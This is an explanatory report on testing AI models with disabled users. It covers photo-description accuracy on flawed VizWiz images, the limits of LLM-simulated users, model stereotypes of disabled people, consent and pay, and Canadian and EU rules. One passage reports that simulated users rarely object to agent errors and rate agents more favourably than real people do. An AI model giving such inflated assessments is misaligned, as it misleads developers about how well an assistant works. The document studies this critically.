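Existing data from users can make a test far more realistic without asking them for another session. Garg and colleagues selected 1,859 photos of packaged products from VizWiz, a public collection of photos taken by blind people. Of these, 1,130 were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. They recorded the product, brand and variety in each photo, had four models describe it, and checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description counted as correct only if it got all the key details right.

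| Model | Clear photos | Photos with any flaw | Photos with several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Newer models would probably score higher, but the drop from the first column to the second suggests that any test using only clear pictures can overstate how well a model handles flawed ones. Someone relying on such a test could even choose the wrong model, since Molmo was slightly ahead of Llama on clear photos but eight points behind on flawed ones. On the 55 photos whose only flaw was rotation, Llama got 70.9% right and Molmo 34.5%.

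The researchers, who are all sighted, first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about what they needed to know. The error they encountered most often was a true description that left out something important, such as "beans" without the kind of beans. A test that counted only false statements would miss this error. The survey also suggests including medicines in the test, since 39 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label.

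Even this test is probably too easy. Its photos come from a set that most crowdworkers could describe, and the researchers dropped products they could not identify with confidence. They also could not reliably score expiry dates or ingredient lists, though respondents wanted that information. The work took four people more than three months, which helps explain why such datasets are scarce. A developer who pays for one should keep part of it unpublished, because later models may train on anything public.

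### Simulated disabled users

Many developers now test assistants on simulated users, which are language models told to play a person with a particular goal. They are cheap and can run continuously. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators gave full information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. One simulator, GPT-5.1, also rated the agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise found that simulated users cause less friction and give much more positive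 feedback than real users do.

Neither study was about disability, and both problems are likely to be worse for disabled users. A simulated user and a person who cannot object easily may both let an error pass, but the simulator has processed every word and stated its goal in full, while the person may have missed the error or lacked the energy to mention it.

Models also stereotype disabled people. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared 1,080 social media posts that three models wrote in the role of disabled people with about 1,250 posts by disabled Reddit users. Depending on the model, 96% to 99.7% of the generated posts were positive in tone, while 53% of the real ones were negative. The models favoured words such as "grateful" and "journey", and the real users wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money. The study's classifier found no sign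 of depression even in the posts GPT-4o-mini wrote as somebody with depression.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because people often go to such forums with a problem, one of the six forums was about depression, and the prompts asked the models to introduce themselves. The models are also old. Still, testers will learn little about when users get fed up from a simulated user who is nearly always cheerful.

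Other stereotypes are less flattering. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that mentioning a disability could make models more likely to guess that a person had a low income, especially for speech, mobility and genetic conditions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) suggests a more general cause, though it studied political views and nationality instead of disability. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, compared with 60 to 69% among simulated ones. If models also exaggerate how much blindness shapes a person's attitudes, a hundred simulated blind users are closer to one user repeated a hundred times than to a hundred different people, and there is little point in reporting results for each "person".

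Checking simulated people for stereotypes is also difficult. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a stereotype detector to Persona-L, a tool that lets designers chat with a simulated person with Down syndrome. The detector scored 99% on stereotypes about the condition, but the test set seems to have held only 34 such sentences, and GPT-4 had expanded most of the material from 30 examples. The researchers then interviewed ten carers and professionals, who traced stereotypes to the tone and the interface as well as the content. They interviewed nobody with Down syndrome and treated carers as reliable proxies, but it is doubtful that carers can speak reliably for another person's feelings. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) relays the concern that using simulated participants creates an illusion of involvement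 while silencing real people.

Simulating a user's input signal works better than simulating the user. A developer can replay recordings of a woman's switch presses, add errors at a rate of 20%, and check whether three noes in a row still cancel the tea. The developer doesn't have to make assumptions about what she is like to run this test. It can also find crashes and obvious faults before she spends an afternoon on the study.

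### Consent, dissent and pay

Consent means an informed agreement to take part. Someone who cannot give legal consent may still assent (show that they are willing) or dissent (show that they are not). Before the first session, the researcher should ask the person, and people who know them, how the person shows that they want to stop. Any of those signs should end the session, even if a relative has signed a consent form. The researcher should also report how many people stopped and when. If three of 12 participants push the device away, a 90% success rate among the other nine overstates how well the assistant works for the whole group.

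Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a national standard, requires that people who agreed to the use of their data be able to withdraw it from any or all uses, at any time and without negative consequences. Withdrawal is hard to honour once a model has trained on the data, so test logs should stay out of training unless the user separately agrees. The standard also holds that consent is meaningful only if refusing is a real option, which it isn't for a man whose only speaking device belongs to the study.

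Logs also contain other people's words and secrets, and a blind user's photo may show private things the user did not know were in the frame. Users need to be able to pause logging and delete messages before a researcher reads them. Removing names is not enough, because the only person in a town who types by eye gaze is easy to recognise. According to the standard, disability data is unusually identifiable and must not be traceable to a person. In practice, this means publishing individual results without a diagnosis or place, and keeping the logs private.

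Rating methods have to suit the rater. Choosing between two recordings is easier than placing one on a seven-point scale, and repeating the choice with the order reversed shows whether the person simply picks whichever comes second. AAC users should not rate a device through that same device, since its predictions may suggest the answer. Under the Canadian standard, organisations should not use AI to analyse the emotions of disabled people, which rules out using it to read satisfaction from the faces of those who cannot fill in a form.

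The standard requires fair pay for disabled testers but doesn't set a rate. Paying by the task would be unfair, because at 50p for a ten-word message, an average keyboard user in Koester and Arthanat's review would earn £37.50 an hour and an average switch user £5. Paying for time avoids this. Testers who stop early should still get the full amount, so that they have no financial reason to hide distress. Garg and colleagues paid each person $20 for a survey of about ten minutes, on a form that worked with screen readers.

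Disabled people should also help design the test, because the most important choices, such as which tasks to include and which errors are serious, come before anyone is tested. The Canadian standard requires evaluation tools to be accessible to disabled staff, and disabled people made up at least 30% of the experts on its committee. But the final test needs people who had no part in designing the assistant, because taking part in design may lead to overtrust, according to the subtitle of *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*.

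### What standards and laws require

The Canadian standard comes closest to requiring the kind of evaluation described here. Organisations that follow it must report results separately for disabled people, have disabled people test a system before it is deployed, and keep a public register of harms and complaints. If a system no longer meets the criteria for accessibility or fair treatment, they must stop using it until they fix the problem. The standard also warns against synthetic data that does not reflect real disability, which is a reason against training on simulated users.

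Under the standard, systems should perform "comparably" for disabled people, but it sets no figure for this and no minimum number of testers. Separate results for "people with disabilities" could still average a blind lawyer's results with those of a man who has severe dementia. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or regulation makes it binding.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 regulation gave providers of high-risk systems in eight listed areas 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, to comply with duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. It clearly covers chatbots, but it is less clear what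 it requires of a device that speaks a sentence its user picked from a model's suggestions.

According to the European Parliament's press notice *AI Act* (2026), the changes keep the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, but for these users the bigger problem may be that the requirements often won't cover their assistants. The eight high-risk areas include hiring, education and access to essential services, so an app that reads labels or a device that speaks will usually fall outside them, though some products may count as high-risk medical devices. Whatever the category, the Act bans AI that exploits a person's disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant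 harm.

Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. A care provider or health service could write the Canadian clauses into its contract, including the one calling for neutral experts to check a system before purchase. It could also ask the seller for results from people like its own residents.
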